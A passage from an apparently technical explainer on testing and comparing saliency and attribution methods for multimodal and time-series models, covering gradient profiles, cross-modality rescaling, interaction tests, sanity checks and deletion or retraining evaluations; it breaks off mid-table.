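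The procedure adds a lot of computation. With 50 time steps and 50 channels, the full procedure needs 2,550 new maps, or 300 if the threshold keeps only the top tenth of the time steps. For a 12-word clip with 300 numbers per word, the full procedure needs 3,612. Ismail and colleagues also suggest masking groups of channels together. Treating words, voice and face as three groups would reduce the number to 48, but the map would then show only which modality mattered at each word.

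The description of the third step is ambiguous. The text describes masking a channel at one time step, but the notation sets that channel to 0 at every time step. Software that follows the notation gives a channel the same score throughout the clip. If pitch outscores energy at one word, it does so by the same ratio at every other word that passes the threshold, so the map can't show that pitch mattered more at "movie" and energy mattered more at "different".

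Rescaling is also limited because it measures changes in the map instead of changes in the prediction. In a linear model, the plain gradient is the same for every input, so masking never changes the map and every rescaled score is 0, even for an input that determines the prediction. Integrated gradients avoid this because a cell's score drops to 0 when its value is set to the baseline. They would be the better method to rescale for a nearly linear network.

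### When the answer isn't at any one moment

Some properties of a clip, such as a gradual rise in a reviewer's pitch, belong to the whole sequence rather than to any single time step. A model could use the slope of the best-fitting line through the pitch values as a sign of enthusiasm. For five words, the derivatives of that slope with respect to the five pitch values are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A map of their absolute values is highest at the first and last words and 0 at the middle word. The map would be the same for every five-word recording, whether the pitch rose, fell or stayed level.

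Gradients are even harder to interpret when a model responds to frequency. Suppose a model measures the strength of a regular wobble in the voice by comparing the recording with waves of that frequency. The gradient is also a wave, so the gradient map has peaks at the crests and troughs of the wobble and zeros in between. If the wobble starts a quarter of a cycle later, the model's output stays the same, but the map's peaks move to where its zeros were. Each value in the map is correct, but a reader could easily mistake the highlighted moments for separate events.

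Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) describe a systematic failure of saliency methods in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*. The journal version, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), reports ten experiments on simulated single-channel series. The class depended on a short, distinctive shape at a certain point in four experiments, and on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the series' main wave in the other six. The researchers applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, and the gradient-free methods LIME and Kernel SHAP. When the class depended on a property of the whole wave, the methods did not produce interpretable maps.

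The networks had mostly learned the task. All six reached at least 90% accuracy when the class depended on frequency or amplitude. When it depended on phase, four reached at least 95%, but two LSTMs got only 52% and 54%, so a poor map from either of those two is weak evidence against the saliency method. Three networks also reached at least 98% on recordings of machine bearings.

The journal version recommends showing a similar series from the other class next to the original. In the phase and amplitude experiments, this made the difference between the peaks visible. A developer who already suspects that frequency matters can also compute the frequencies, feed them to the model as inputs and explain the model in terms of them. Schröder and Zamanian consider integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input-cell attention the best candidates for further development.

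Even without retraining the model, one can express the explanation in terms other than time steps. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends integrated gradients to any representation of a series, such as a list of frequencies, as long as the conversion is differentiable and can be reversed without loss. For the wobble detector, the whole score would then fall on a single frequency instead of being spread over dozens of moments.

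Describing the series differently, for example by its frequencies, may also help with baselines. Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that it is unclear what the absence of a feature means in a time series. It is clearer for a frequency, because a voice whose wobble has a strength of 0 is steady.

Having only one value per word limits what any frequency method can find. A clip with twelve words in 4.2 seconds has about 2.9 values per second, which can represent oscillations of up to about 1.4 cycles per second. A vocal tremor of five cycles per second would mostly average out before the model received the data.

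The gradient profile is also misleading for trends. Suppose a more positive f makes the generated pitch rise more steeply over 12 words while leaving its average unchanged. If a unit of f adds one unit of slope, the derivative runs from −5.5 at the first word to 5.5 at the last. After squaring, the profile is 30.25 at both ends and 0.25 at the middle two words. A reader might conclude that the reviewer expressed an opinion at the start and the end. Plotting the derivatives with their signs would show a steady increase from the first word to the last.

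### Transformers, newer models and larger units

A transformer can connect the first word to the output directly, so the gradient does not need to pass through 49 memory updates. This should reduce vanishing saliency, but it does not solve the problem of trends and frequencies.

State-space models, a newer family of sequence models, also update a memory step by step. If one keeps 90% of its memory at each step, the same 0.006 remains after 49 steps. In some of these models, the share kept depends on the current word, so the fading differs from clip to clip, and averaging over many clips would correct only part of it. One could test for the effect in a trained model by repeating the 2019 experiment with the only useful signal near the beginning or in the middle.

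Two more recent studies both tested convolutional networks, so they do not settle how much of this happens in practice. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t get me wrong*, applied nine saliency methods to six varied datasets and report that such methods often give conflicting explanations of time series.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single time step is the wrong unit for scoring importance. A cardiologist reads a heartbeat as a few named waves, and two measurements of the same height can mean different things in different waves. The method therefore scores whole regions. It replaces a region with a plausible generated one, reruns the model, and averages the effects over many combinations of kept and replaced regions.

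They evaluated the scores by checking how well the ranking of regions matched the change in the prediction when they removed each region. With plausible replacements, the correlation for heartbeats was 0.83 for their method, 0.52 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for gradient times input. With a cruder form of removal, the correlation for their method fell to 0.37, below the 0.43 for integrated gradients. Their method's advantage therefore depends partly on testing it with the same kind of removal it uses.

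The results also depend on how well the regions are chosen. When the software had to find them itself, the correlation for heartbeats dropped from 0.83 to 0.50. In speech, phrases are an obvious choice, so "very profound and deep" would receive one score instead of four. Smearing from one word to the next within the phrase would then affect the scores less, and a rise in pitch across the phrase would count as a single event. A rise across the whole review would still be split between phrases.

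## Can gradients be compared between words, voice and face?

Raw gradient sizes cannot be compared between words, voice and face. The voice profile may be far higher than the face profile only because a developer chose hertz as the unit of pitch. Rescaling can remove the effect of such choices, but each method of rescaling measures something different, and none shows how the modalities interact.

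### Units and channel counts

Suppose raising one entry of f by one unit raises the generated pitch at the word "different" by 0.02 kHz and the energy by 0.3. The squares are 0.0004 and 0.09, so energy scores 225 times as high as pitch. If the decoder generates pitch in hertz instead, the same response is 20 Hz and its square is 400, so pitch scores more than 4,000 times as high as energy. If pitch responds most at one word and energy at another, changing the unit also moves the peak of the voice profile.

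The same change has the opposite effect on the input gradient. A rating that rises by 10 points per kilohertz rises by 0.01 points per hertz, so the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of a million. Pitch recorded and generated in hertz therefore looks crucial in the profile but irrelevant in a map of squared input gradients.

Having more channels also raises a modality's score, because the profile sums the squared derivatives of all its channels. If 300 word channels and 30 face channels all have a derivative of 0.1, the words score 3 and the face scores 0.3. Overlapping channels inflate the sum further. Tsai and colleagues use face features that include both muscle movements and emotions, so a smile may count once as raised lip corners and again as joy.

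### What each remedy measures

| Remedy | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise the channels | Divide each derivative by the channel's standard deviation | How large is the response compared with the channel's normal variation? |
| Average over channels | Divide the modality's sum by its number of channels | How strongly does a typical channel respond? |
| Divide by the usual level | Divide the profile by the modality's average over many clips | Is the response at this word unusually strong for this modality? |

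Standardising removes the units, but the result depends on whether one measures variation across all speakers or within one speaker. Suppose pitch has a standard deviation of 40 Hz across all speakers but 15 Hz within one speaker's clips. A response of 20 Hz is then 0.5 or 1.33 standard deviations, and after squaring, the scores differ by a factor of about seven. The spread within a speaker seems more suitable for sentiment, since having a deep or high voice has little to do with a speaker's opinion of the film.

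Averaging squared derivatives over channels corrects for the number of channels, but it lowers a modality's score when the model responds mainly to one of its channels. If brow lowering has a standardised derivative of 1 and the other 29 face channels have 0, the mean square for the face is 0.03. If the voice has two channels, each with a derivative of 0.3, its mean square is 0.09. The voice therefore ranks higher, even though the model responds most strongly to brow lowering.

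If the decoder is linear, and the entries of f have a variance of 1 and are independent of each other and of the private factor, the sum of a generated channel's squared standardised derivatives is the share of its variance that comes from f. For example, a pitch response of 0.5 means that 25% of the variance in pitch comes from f. Averaging these sums over a modality's channels gives the average share for that modality. Real decoders are nonlinear, so this is only a rough guide.

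Dividing each profile by its usual level helps to find unusual moments, but it removes the overall difference between modalities because every modality then has an average of 1. Suppose the word profile is usually 40 and reaches 60 at "different", while the face profile is usually 0.2 and reaches 0.8. Division gives 1.5 for the words and 4 for the face. The face has risen more relative to its usual level, but this doesn't mean that the face affects f more than the words do.

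Comparison is easier on the input side, where every modality affects the same rating. If replacing the face at "different" with its baseline changes the rating by 0.6, and replacing the word changes it by 0.9, both numbers are in rating points, regardless of the inputs' units and channel counts. Integrated gradients are also in rating points, because they multiply the change in rating per hertz by a difference in hertz. The comparison still depends on the baselines, but readers can examine those.

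### What averaging over a word hides

Averaging the voice and face over each word can remove a cue before the model receives it. A pitch that rises from 160 to 200 Hz during "different" has the same average as one that falls from 200 to 160 Hz, although the rise may sound like a question and the fall like a statement. A sigh between two words is left out of both averages, so it is lost unless the software gives pauses their own time steps. A low score for the voice may therefore be due to the averaging, even if the speaker's voice carried a useful cue.

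Averaging also limits how precisely a gradient can locate a moment. If a word covers ten video frames, each frame's derivative is a tenth of the derivative for the word's average. All ten are equal, whether a frown lasted three frames or the whole word.

Comparing modalities at one word also requires accurate alignment. Tsai and colleagues report that the voice features of three of their other datasets originally had the wrong sampling rate, which misaligned the modalities. They used corrected features, but with the original ones, a voice peak at "different" could have belonged to a neighbouring word.

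### The two dataset-level measures

Tsai and colleagues used the dependence ratios and the missing-modality test to compare whole modalities across a dataset. They calculated the ratios for the sentiment corpus and for POM, a set of 903 film-review videos rated for speaker traits.

| Measure | Words | Voice | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence ratio, sentiment corpus | 0.307 | 0.107 | 0.030 |
| Dependence ratio, POM | 1.090 | 0.898 | 0.996 |
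| Two-class accuracy without the modality (78.1% with all) | 62.0% | 74.3% | 76.4% |
| Seven-class accuracy without the modality (36.2% with all) | 21.7% | 35.4% | 35.0% |

To compute a dependence ratio, they average the generated series over time, which leaves one list of numbers per clip. They then build two tables of similarities between clips, one from f and the other from the averaged lists. The normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion works like a correlation between the two tables. For example, it is high if clips with similar values of f also have similar generated voices. They repeat the calculation with the private factor in place of f and divide the first result by the second.

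The division makes the ratio hard to interpret on its own. Dependences of 0.3 on f and 0.9 on the private factor give the same ratio as dependences of 0.1 and 0.3, although f matters three times as much in the first case.

Scale also affects this measure, because the similarity between two clips falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Tsai and colleagues fix the rate of this fall with a bandwidth of 1.0. With the usual formula, a difference of 0.1 in every channel gives a similarity of 0.86 for 30 channels but only 0.22 for 300. If all clips are so far apart that each is similar only to itself, the measure is 1 even when the factor and the generated series are unrelated. Ratios near 1, like those for POM, could arise in this way or because both factors matter about equally.

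In the missing-modality test, the model infers its codes from the two remaining modalities, so the loss of accuracy reflects only what those two cannot replace. Accuracy falls by 16.1 percentage points without words, 3.8 without voice and 1.7 without the face.

In the sentiment corpus, the ratios and the two-class losses put the three modalities in the same order, but this does not validate the gradient profile over time. Three modalities have only six possible orders, so two unrelated measures would agree one time in six. Neither measure contains any information about time steps. Randomly shuffling every profile could move the peak from "different" to "this" without changing either row of the table. The order is also not entirely stable, since losing the face lowers seven-class accuracy slightly more than losing the voice does.

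### Redundancy and sarcasm

The three losses add up to 21.6 points, while the full model is 27.9 points more accurate than always choosing the more common class, which is right 50.2% of the time. The 6.3-point difference may partly reflect cues that several modalities share, because the model can lose any one copy of such a cue without losing accuracy. But separate losses in accuracy need not sum to the total gain, so this is only weak evidence.

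Two invented models show what happens when modalities overlap or interact. In the redundant model, a positive word w and a cheerful voice v carry the same cue, and either is enough for the top score of 1:

rating = min(1, w + v), with w = 1 and v = 1

In the sarcasm model, v is 1 for a sincere voice and −1 for a mocking one, which reverses the meaning of the word:

rating = w × v, with w = 2 and v = −1

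The baselines are no cue at all in the redundant model, and a neutral word (w = 0) in a sincere voice (v = 1) in the sarcasm model. The word then receives these scores:

| Score for the word | Redundant model | Sarcasm model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −1 |
| Change when added to the baseline alone | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution when removed on its own, with the voice still present | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley value (average of the previous two rows) | 0.5 | 0 |

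In the redundant model, the gradient and removal each give no importance to either the word or the voice, yet removing the word and the voice together lowers the rating from 1 to 0. Training could also produce an equally accurate model that relies on the word alone, so a score of zero for the voice would not mean that the voice contained no sentiment.

In the sarcasm model, the word raises the rating by 2 in a sincere voice and lowers it by 2 in a mocking one. The Shapley value averages these effects to zero, even though the sarcasm depends on the word. The signed gradient also averages to zero over equal numbers of sincere and mocking clips. Squaring the gradients before averaging prevents this cancellation, but it also removes their signs, so the result doesn't show that the voice reverses the word's effect.

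The gradient profile cannot show interactions such as a voice that reverses the meaning of the words, because the encoder has to compute them before the separate decoders run.

### Second-order gradients

One way to detect an interaction is to ask whether changing the voice changes the gradient for the word. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, define an interaction between two inputs as any effect that one cannot write as a function of one input plus a function of the other. Their test takes the derivative with respect to both inputs in turn:

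∂²F / ∂w ∂v

Two inputs, w and v, interact if the square of their second-order gradient, averaged over many examples, is above zero. For F = 2w + 3v, the first derivative with respect to w is 2, which does not depend on v, so the second-order gradient is 0. For F = w × v, the first derivative with respect to w is v, so the second-order gradient is 1.

Liang and colleagues mostly apply the method to images and text. In one example, they differentiate a model's output with respect to the word "birds", then differentiate the result with respect to each part of the image. The largest values are in the parts that show the birds. For a film review, one could start from the word "great" and look for moments in the voice that change the word's effect on the output.

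Their mathematical claim that the test detects every interaction holds for smooth functions but not for functions with sharp bends. The redundant model above is a counterexample. Its rating rises at a constant rate up to the bend and then stays at 1, so the second-order gradient is 0 on both sides of the bend and undefined at it. The test can miss interactions in piecewise-linear networks for the same reason.

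Another weakness of the implementation is that it can miss interactions. Each word is represented by many numbers, so the first gradient is a list, and Liang and colleagues sum its entries before differentiating again. If F = (w₁ − w₂) × v, the list is (v, −v), which sums to 0, so the computed interaction is 0 even though the word and v interact. The same cancellation spoils a gradient profile when a programmer sums the channels too early. Second-order gradients also have units, such as rating points per unit of a word vector per hertz, so comparing their sizes takes the same care as comparing those of ordinary gradients.

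### Separating effects by recombining clips

Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, separate the effects without derivatives. They pair the words of one example with the image of another, run the model on every combination and average the outputs. The method works in the same way for words and voice. Suppose a model gives these ratings:

| Word | Sincere voice | Mocking voice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
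| "great" | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| "dull" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Taken separately, the word and the voice contribute the word's average rating plus the voice's average rating minus the overall average. For "great" in a mocking voice, this is 1 + (−1) − 0 = 0. The actual rating is −1, so the interaction is −1.

This result depends on the clips used to compute the averages. If only one voice in ten is mocking, the separate effects add up to 0.8 and the interaction becomes −1.8, although the model has not changed. A report of the interaction should therefore also describe the clips.

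Lyu and colleagues then explain each part with LIME, which alters pieces of the input many times and fits a linear model to the outputs. In one photograph, a glass bottle stands on a glass table, and the question is what the table is made of. Without the separation, LIME highlights both objects. For the image-only part, it highlights the bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which suggest the answer "glass". For the interaction part, it highlights only the table, the subject of the question.

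Another test of the method used synthetic data with a known answer. Each example had two lists of ten numbers, and its label depended on the sum of all the numbers plus the products of matching pairs. For a network with 97.3% accuracy, the separated explanations had correlations of 0.98 with the true single-list effects and about 0.95 with the true interactions. Without the separation, LIME's correlations were 0.63 to 0.70, because it mixed the two kinds of effect.

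When the question about real images was changed, one model's image-only explanation moved by a cosine distance of 0.001 and its interaction explanation by 0.808. The first result is weak evidence because the calculation removes the question's influence from the image-only part by design. The change in the interaction explanation is more informative, since it shows that the model's use of the image depended on the question.

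Lyu and colleagues tested only pairs of modalities. Running a model on every combination of modalities from 50 examples takes 2,500 runs with two modalities and 125,000 with three. Three modalities also have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Speech is also hard to recombine, because the voice from an eight-word clip does not line up with the words of a twelve-word clip.

### Text and images in large models

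Scores for words and images can also be on different scales in models that treat both as tokens in the same sequence. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Evidence* that existing attribution methods for vision-language models tend to rank text above relevant parts of the image. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of these methods put no part of the image among the ten most important tokens. Many of the top-ranked tokens were option letters and punctuation.

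A high rank for text can be correct, because some questions depend more on the text. Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, therefore measures how much each modality matters before comparing tokens. It masks all the image tokens, then all the text tokens, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the model's response falls each time.

Suppose the fall is 2 when the image is removed, 5 when the text is removed and 6 when both are removed. The Shapley value of the image is the average of the effect of removing it alone (2) and the effect of removing it when the text is already missing (6 − 5 = 1), which is 1.5. The text gets 4.5, so the image's share is a quarter. If the original image scores add up to 0.1 and the text scores to 0.9, the method multiplies every image score by 3. The totals are then 0.3 and 0.9, which gives the image a quarter of the total, and the image tokens keep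 their order.

VTRACE also subtracts each modality's average contribution from its tokens. It then follows indirect routes, in which part of an image affects a word of the model's reasoning and that word affects the answer. In one picture, direct attribution ranked an officer's cap 164th among 176 image patches, while adding up all the routes ranked it second.

On six visual reasoning benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues restored tokens in order of importance and measured how quickly the original response became likely again. Rescaling between modalities raised the average score from 0.602 to 0.610, while including the indirect routes raised it from 0.470 to 0.610. Omitting those routes was therefore a much larger problem than the mismatch of scales. The test somewhat favours the rescaling, because both the test and the rescaling rely on how the response's likelihood changes when tokens are missing.

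### Video, audio and text in a brain-encoding model

A similar calculation works for three modalities. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted a large multimodal model to predict the brain activity of four people watching the television series *Friends*. They ran the model on all eight combinations of video, audio and text, replacing each omitted modality with an average that carried no content, and computed each modality's Shapley value for prediction accuracy.

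Video accounted for 72.5% of the accuracy in early visual cortex, and audio for 72.9% in auditory cortex. These results match what neuroscientists know about the two areas, which makes the method more credible. The choice of baseline mattered little. When Ying and colleagues used content from another part of the recordings instead of the average, the new maps correlated with the originals at 0.994.

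A version of the model without audio reached a correlation of 0.303 with measured brain activity, compared with 0.326 for the full model. This loss of about 7% is much smaller than audio's share of 72.9%, but the loss is averaged over the whole brain, while the share applies only to auditory cortex. The other modalities may also have replaced some of the missing information, since the transcript contains the same words as the soundtrack.

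The shares reflect the particular trained model as well as the recordings. Adapting the model to brain data raised audio's contribution by 39% and lowered text's by 17%. The dominant modality changed in 249 of the 1,000 brain regions, always to audio.

Ying and colleagues also traced where each modality's information ended up inside the network. In the adapted model, 15.3% of the prediction came from information that had moved to another modality's tokens, up from 8.9% before adaptation. The largest part was video information at the audio tokens. A gradient taken at those tokens would therefore attribute information from the video to the audio. Identifying the original modality requires tracing the information back to the recorded inputs.

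## How can an explanation be tested against the model?

Any explanation of a model implies predictions about the model's behavior, which one can check by changing something and running the model again. One changes f to test the gradient profile and the recording to test an input gradient. These tests need no human judges, but their results depend heavily on what one changes and by how much.

### Moving the factor

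The first test is to add a small amount, 0.01, to one entry of f, keep the private factors fixed, decode again and subtract the original output. Each generated number should have changed by about 0.01 times its derivative with respect to that entry. If we repeat this for every entry, the sum of the squared changes at a time step, divided by 0.01², should match the height of the profile there.

This mainly tests the software. It would catch code that sums the channels too early and reports 13 instead of 9. The move shouldn't be too small, because software usually stores numbers with about seven digits, and a change of 0.0000001 could be rounded away.

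Larger moves test whether the profile still holds for the kind of difference that exists between real clips. Suppose f is a single number, currently 0, with a standard deviation of 1 across clips. The decoder generates one number at each of three time steps:

| Step | Generated number | Slope at f = 0 | Move of 0.1: predicted, actual change | Move of 2: predicted, actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
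| 1 | tanh(2f) | 2 | 0.200, 0.197 | 4, 1.0 |
| 2 | f | 1 | 0.100, 0.100 | 2, 2.0 |
| 3 | f²/2 | 0 | 0.000, 0.005 | 0, 2.0 |

The profile is 4, 1, 0. For the small move, every prediction is within 0.005 of the actual change. The large move has the least effect at step 1, although the profile is highest there. It has the same effect at steps 2 and 3, although the profile is zero at step 3. It would help if researchers reported how far they can move f before the prediction is off by, say, 20%. At step 1, that distance is about 0.4.

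In *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues made large changes to the latent variables of image models that had six each. They moved one variable at a time from −3 to 3, kept the others fixed and decoded 11 images along the way. GPT-4-vision, a model that takes in images and text, then described what had changed. Some variables produced no clear pattern. When one variable controlled several properties at once, the description usually mentioned only one of them.

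A range of −3 to 3 covers 99.7% of a standard normal distribution, so it would suit the code z in Tsai and colleagues' model. It wouldn't suit f, whose scale is arbitrary, unless one first divided each entry by its standard deviation. Changing one entry alone can also create a combination that no real clip has, and we can learn little from the decoder's response to it.

### Swapping the factor between clips

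A swap partly avoids this problem by taking the new factor from another real clip. One decodes clip A with its own private factors and clip B's f. The clips can differ in length because f has no time axis. Tsai and colleagues did something similar with images of digits but reported no swaps for speech.

The right prediction for a swap is the Jacobian times the difference between the two factors, which can differ greatly from the profile. At the earlier time step with a profile of 9, the derivatives are (2, 1) for pitch and (0, 2) for energy. If the swap changes f from (−0.8, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.2), the difference is (1.5, −0.1), so pitch should rise by 2.9 and energy fall by 0.2. Energy accounts for 4 of the 9 in the profile but hardly responds to this swap, because it depends only on the second entry of f, which is almost the same in both clips.

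Swapping f between two clips with the same rating is a useful control. If f contains only sentiment, the generated clip should barely change. A large change would mean that f also stores something else, perhaps the speaker or the topic.

One can also feed the generated clip back into the encoder. If the encoder's predicted rating moves from clip A's to clip B's, the decoder has expressed the difference in a form the encoder can detect. However, the encoder and decoder were trained together, so they might share a signal that no listener would hear as sentiment.

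### Random weights and shuffled labels

A profile can pass these tests and still have peaks that don't depend on training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests for this. The first compares the maps before and after trained weights are replaced with random ones, either in the whole network at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so new weights give a new map. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't show what the model has learned.

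The second test uses a model trained on randomly shuffled labels. This model cannot learn a real link between inputs and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed their tests. For an image of a handwritten 0, most methods produced very similar maps whether the labels were real or random. Numerical similarity measures sometimes gave a different result from visual inspection, so it is best to report both.

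*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts that a map should depend on the model but argues that the choice of task can distort the results. A picture of a single digit contains little else to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, both passed this test. The speech equivalent would use clips in which the loudest word isn't the one that expresses the opinion, because otherwise a method that simply favours loud words could look right.

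The weight test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed considerably when the weights were random, and interprets this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result is not enough to support that conclusion, because a method that used the weights to seed a random-number generator would also produce new maps for new weights, and those maps would be meaningless.

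The effect of randomising weights on the gradient profile depends on which part of the model one randomises. The profile doesn't involve the predictor, so giving the predictor random weights leaves every profile unchanged, even though the ratings become meaningless. Random encoder weights change f and the private factors, but a linear decoder has the same Jacobian everywhere, so its profile would stay the same too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) points out that a method can't help with debugging if its maps don't respond to the model's weights. By that standard, the profile can help debug the decoder but not the predictor.

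Shuffling the labels is more informative here because training also rewards reconstruction, which doesn't use the labels. If a model trained on shuffled ratings still has its peaks at the same words, reconstruction is enough to explain the peaks.

This comparison needs a baseline, because two models trained on the correct ratings can also have different profiles. Suppose the profiles of such models have an average correlation of 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 with the shuffled model's profile would then suggest that the ratings made no difference to the profile, while a correlation of 0.1 would suggest that they did. Profiles also correlate if they all rise towards the end of a clip, so one should first subtract the average profile value at each position.

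### Deleting and restoring parts of the recording

The usual test for a saliency map is deletion, which replaces the highest-scoring cells with a baseline, a few at a time, and records the prediction after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the prediction moves away from its original value quickly. Insertion starts with a fully masked input and restores the highest-scoring cells first, so the prediction should return to its original value quickly. For each test, the area under the curve of prediction against the number of cells changed summarises the result.

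Both tests need a random ranking as a control, because masking almost anything changes a prediction. A single random ranking isn't enough for short clips. If one of a clip's twelve words determines the rating, a random ranking has a one in twelve chance of putting that word first and looking perfect.

A more serious problem is that a masked clip may be unlike anything in the training data. No speaker's pitch goes from 182 Hz to 0 and back to 171, so the model never learned to respond to such a recording. Its prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two causes. Masking scattered time steps breaks up local patterns, and filling a stretch with zeros or averages creates abrupt jumps at its edges.

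They instead mask whole segments and fill each one with a straight line between its ends. In the invented clip, this would change the pitch of "movie" and "was" to 174 and 166 Hz, between 182 at "this" and 158 at "different". The result is a plausible voice, but the pitch still falls. If the model relies on that fall, the rating will hardly change, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the pitch of those words was irrelevant. A straight line doesn't help with words, because a point halfway between two word vectors usually isn't a word.

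Masking also changes the context of what remains. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoLaX* that the same local pattern can matter in one sequence and not in another, just as a spike in a heart trace can mean something different during exercise than at rest. When a deletion test removes its tenth word, it measures that word's effect in a clip already missing nine others.

The choice of filling can even determine whether a test detects any difference between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they blacked out parts of the scans, a random ranking scored 0.355 on deletion and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, where lower is better. When they made the transformer ignore those parts instead, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best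 two methods scored 0.336. A transformer that reads text can be made to ignore a word in the same way. With an LSTM, you can leave out the word's whole time step, although this joins words that weren't neighbours.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2019, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes as masking the highest-scoring pixels in the training images and training a new classifier on the result. Masked images are normal for this classifier, so if its accuracy drops sharply, the missing pixels contained useful information. Poolpol and colleagues note that several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings in this test.

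A faithful map can fail this test because the new model may work differently from the original. Suppose the words and the face both show that a reviewer disliked the film, but the original model uses only the words. A faithful map highlights the words. When the words are removed, the new model learns to use the face instead, and accuracy hardly falls.

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure in *TimeSliver*. They keep the highest-scoring time steps, set the rest to zero in the training and test data, and retrain. They then gradually increase the share of time steps they keep and measure the area under the accuracy curve. The table gives this area up to a share of 20%, averaged over four kinds of network. The highest possible value is 20.

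| Ranking | Sleep stages from brain recordings | Machine faults | Animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.33 | 8.89 | 9.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.24 | 14.76 | 8.34 |
| TimeSliver | 14.52 | 14.99 | 11.35 |

TimeSliver is a classifier that Pandey and colleagues designed to be easy to explain. It cuts the series into overlapping segments and computes two descriptions of each, one learned and one that counts how often the values fall into certain ranges. It multiplies the two descriptions and sums the products over all segments. A linear layer turns the total into class scores, so we can calculate how much each segment added to or subtracted from each score.

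Integrated gradients came close to TimeSliver on two datasets but did worse than a random ranking on animal sounds. Pandey and colleagues computed them for one convolutional network, then trained four kinds of network on the time steps selected this way. The test therefore measures how useful those time steps are to networks in general, so integrated gradients may still have been faithful to the original network on animal sounds.

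A bad map can also score well after retraining, because the positions of the removed inputs may reveal the label. Suppose a method always highlights the first word of a positive clip and the last word of a negative one. If we keep only the highlighted word and set the rest to zero, a new model can tell the two classes apart by where the zeros are, even if neither word expresses an opinion.

Pandey and colleagues also tested negative scores by masking the 2% of time steps that count most strongly against a class, which should raise that class's score. In the sleep data, the class score rose by 0.26 with TimeSliver's ranking and by 0.16 with integrated gradients, but fell by 0.11 with a random ranking. The standard deviations were about as large as the effects, between 0.17 and 0.22. In the other two datasets, no method raised the class score by more than 0.02.

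### When opposite effects cancel

Masking several cells together can hide their effects when those effects cancel. Suppose a rating is the sum of four contributions: +2 from "wonderful", −2 from a frown, and +0.5 and +0.4 from two minor words. A perfect ranking by size puts "wonderful" and the frown first, but masking both leaves the rating unchanged. A poor ranking that puts the two minor words first changes the rating by 0.9, so it scores higher on the test.

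Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this flaw has distorted research on time series by favouring methods that only find effects in one direction. They propose masking cells one at a time, in order of absolute score, and adding up the size of every change. They call the total the cumulative prediction difference:

CPD = ‖F(x₀) − F(x₁)‖ + ‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖ + … + ‖F(xₖ₋₁) − F(xₖ)‖

Here F is the list of class probabilities, xₖ is the input without its k highest-scoring cells, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. For the ratings above, the perfect ranking scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the poor one scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-scoring cells first and should be small, because those cells should hardly matter.

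They demonstrated the problem on a recurrent network that predicts whether a patient will die, using intensive-care records from MIMIC-III. They ranked the cells by their integrated-gradients scores, once with signs and once by absolute value. After they masked 10% of the cells, 85.5% of predictions stayed the same with the signed ranking and 97.4% with the absolute one, so the signed ranking seemed much better. The cumulative difference over 50 cells instead favored the absolute ranking, at 0.342 compared with 0.248 for the signed one.

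Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking that alternates between positive and negative cells can inflate the new measure's total. If a method removes only supporting evidence, the probability soon approaches 0 and can't fall much further. Alternating keeps the probability in the middle of its range, where each removal has a larger effect. They therefore ask that methods not use the signs to order the cells. Masking one cell at a time also doesn't make the masked inputs more realistic.

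### A different path for integrated gradients

Jang and colleagues' second contribution, also called TIMING, is a modified version of integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, the usual path shrinks all time steps by the same factor, so the pattern over time keeps its shape and the method never measures the effect of removing part of it. TIMING keeps random stretches of the series at their recorded values and shrinks only the rest. This also keeps the inputs along the path closer to real data. To save time, the method draws a new random selection at each point on the path instead of computing a full path for every selection.

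The scores no longer add up to the change in output. In the earlier example of s = u × v, with u = 2 and v = 5, ordinary integrated gradients gave each input 5. If v stays at its recorded value, u scores 10. If v stays there half the time, the average score of u is 7.5. The same holds for v, so the scores add up to 15 although the output is 10. A user can still rank moments with such scores, but can't treat them as shares of the prediction.

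The next table gives the cumulative prediction difference on six datasets after masking 10% of the cells, either with zeros or with averages.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients, zeros | TIMING, zeros | Integrated gradients, averages | TIMING, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
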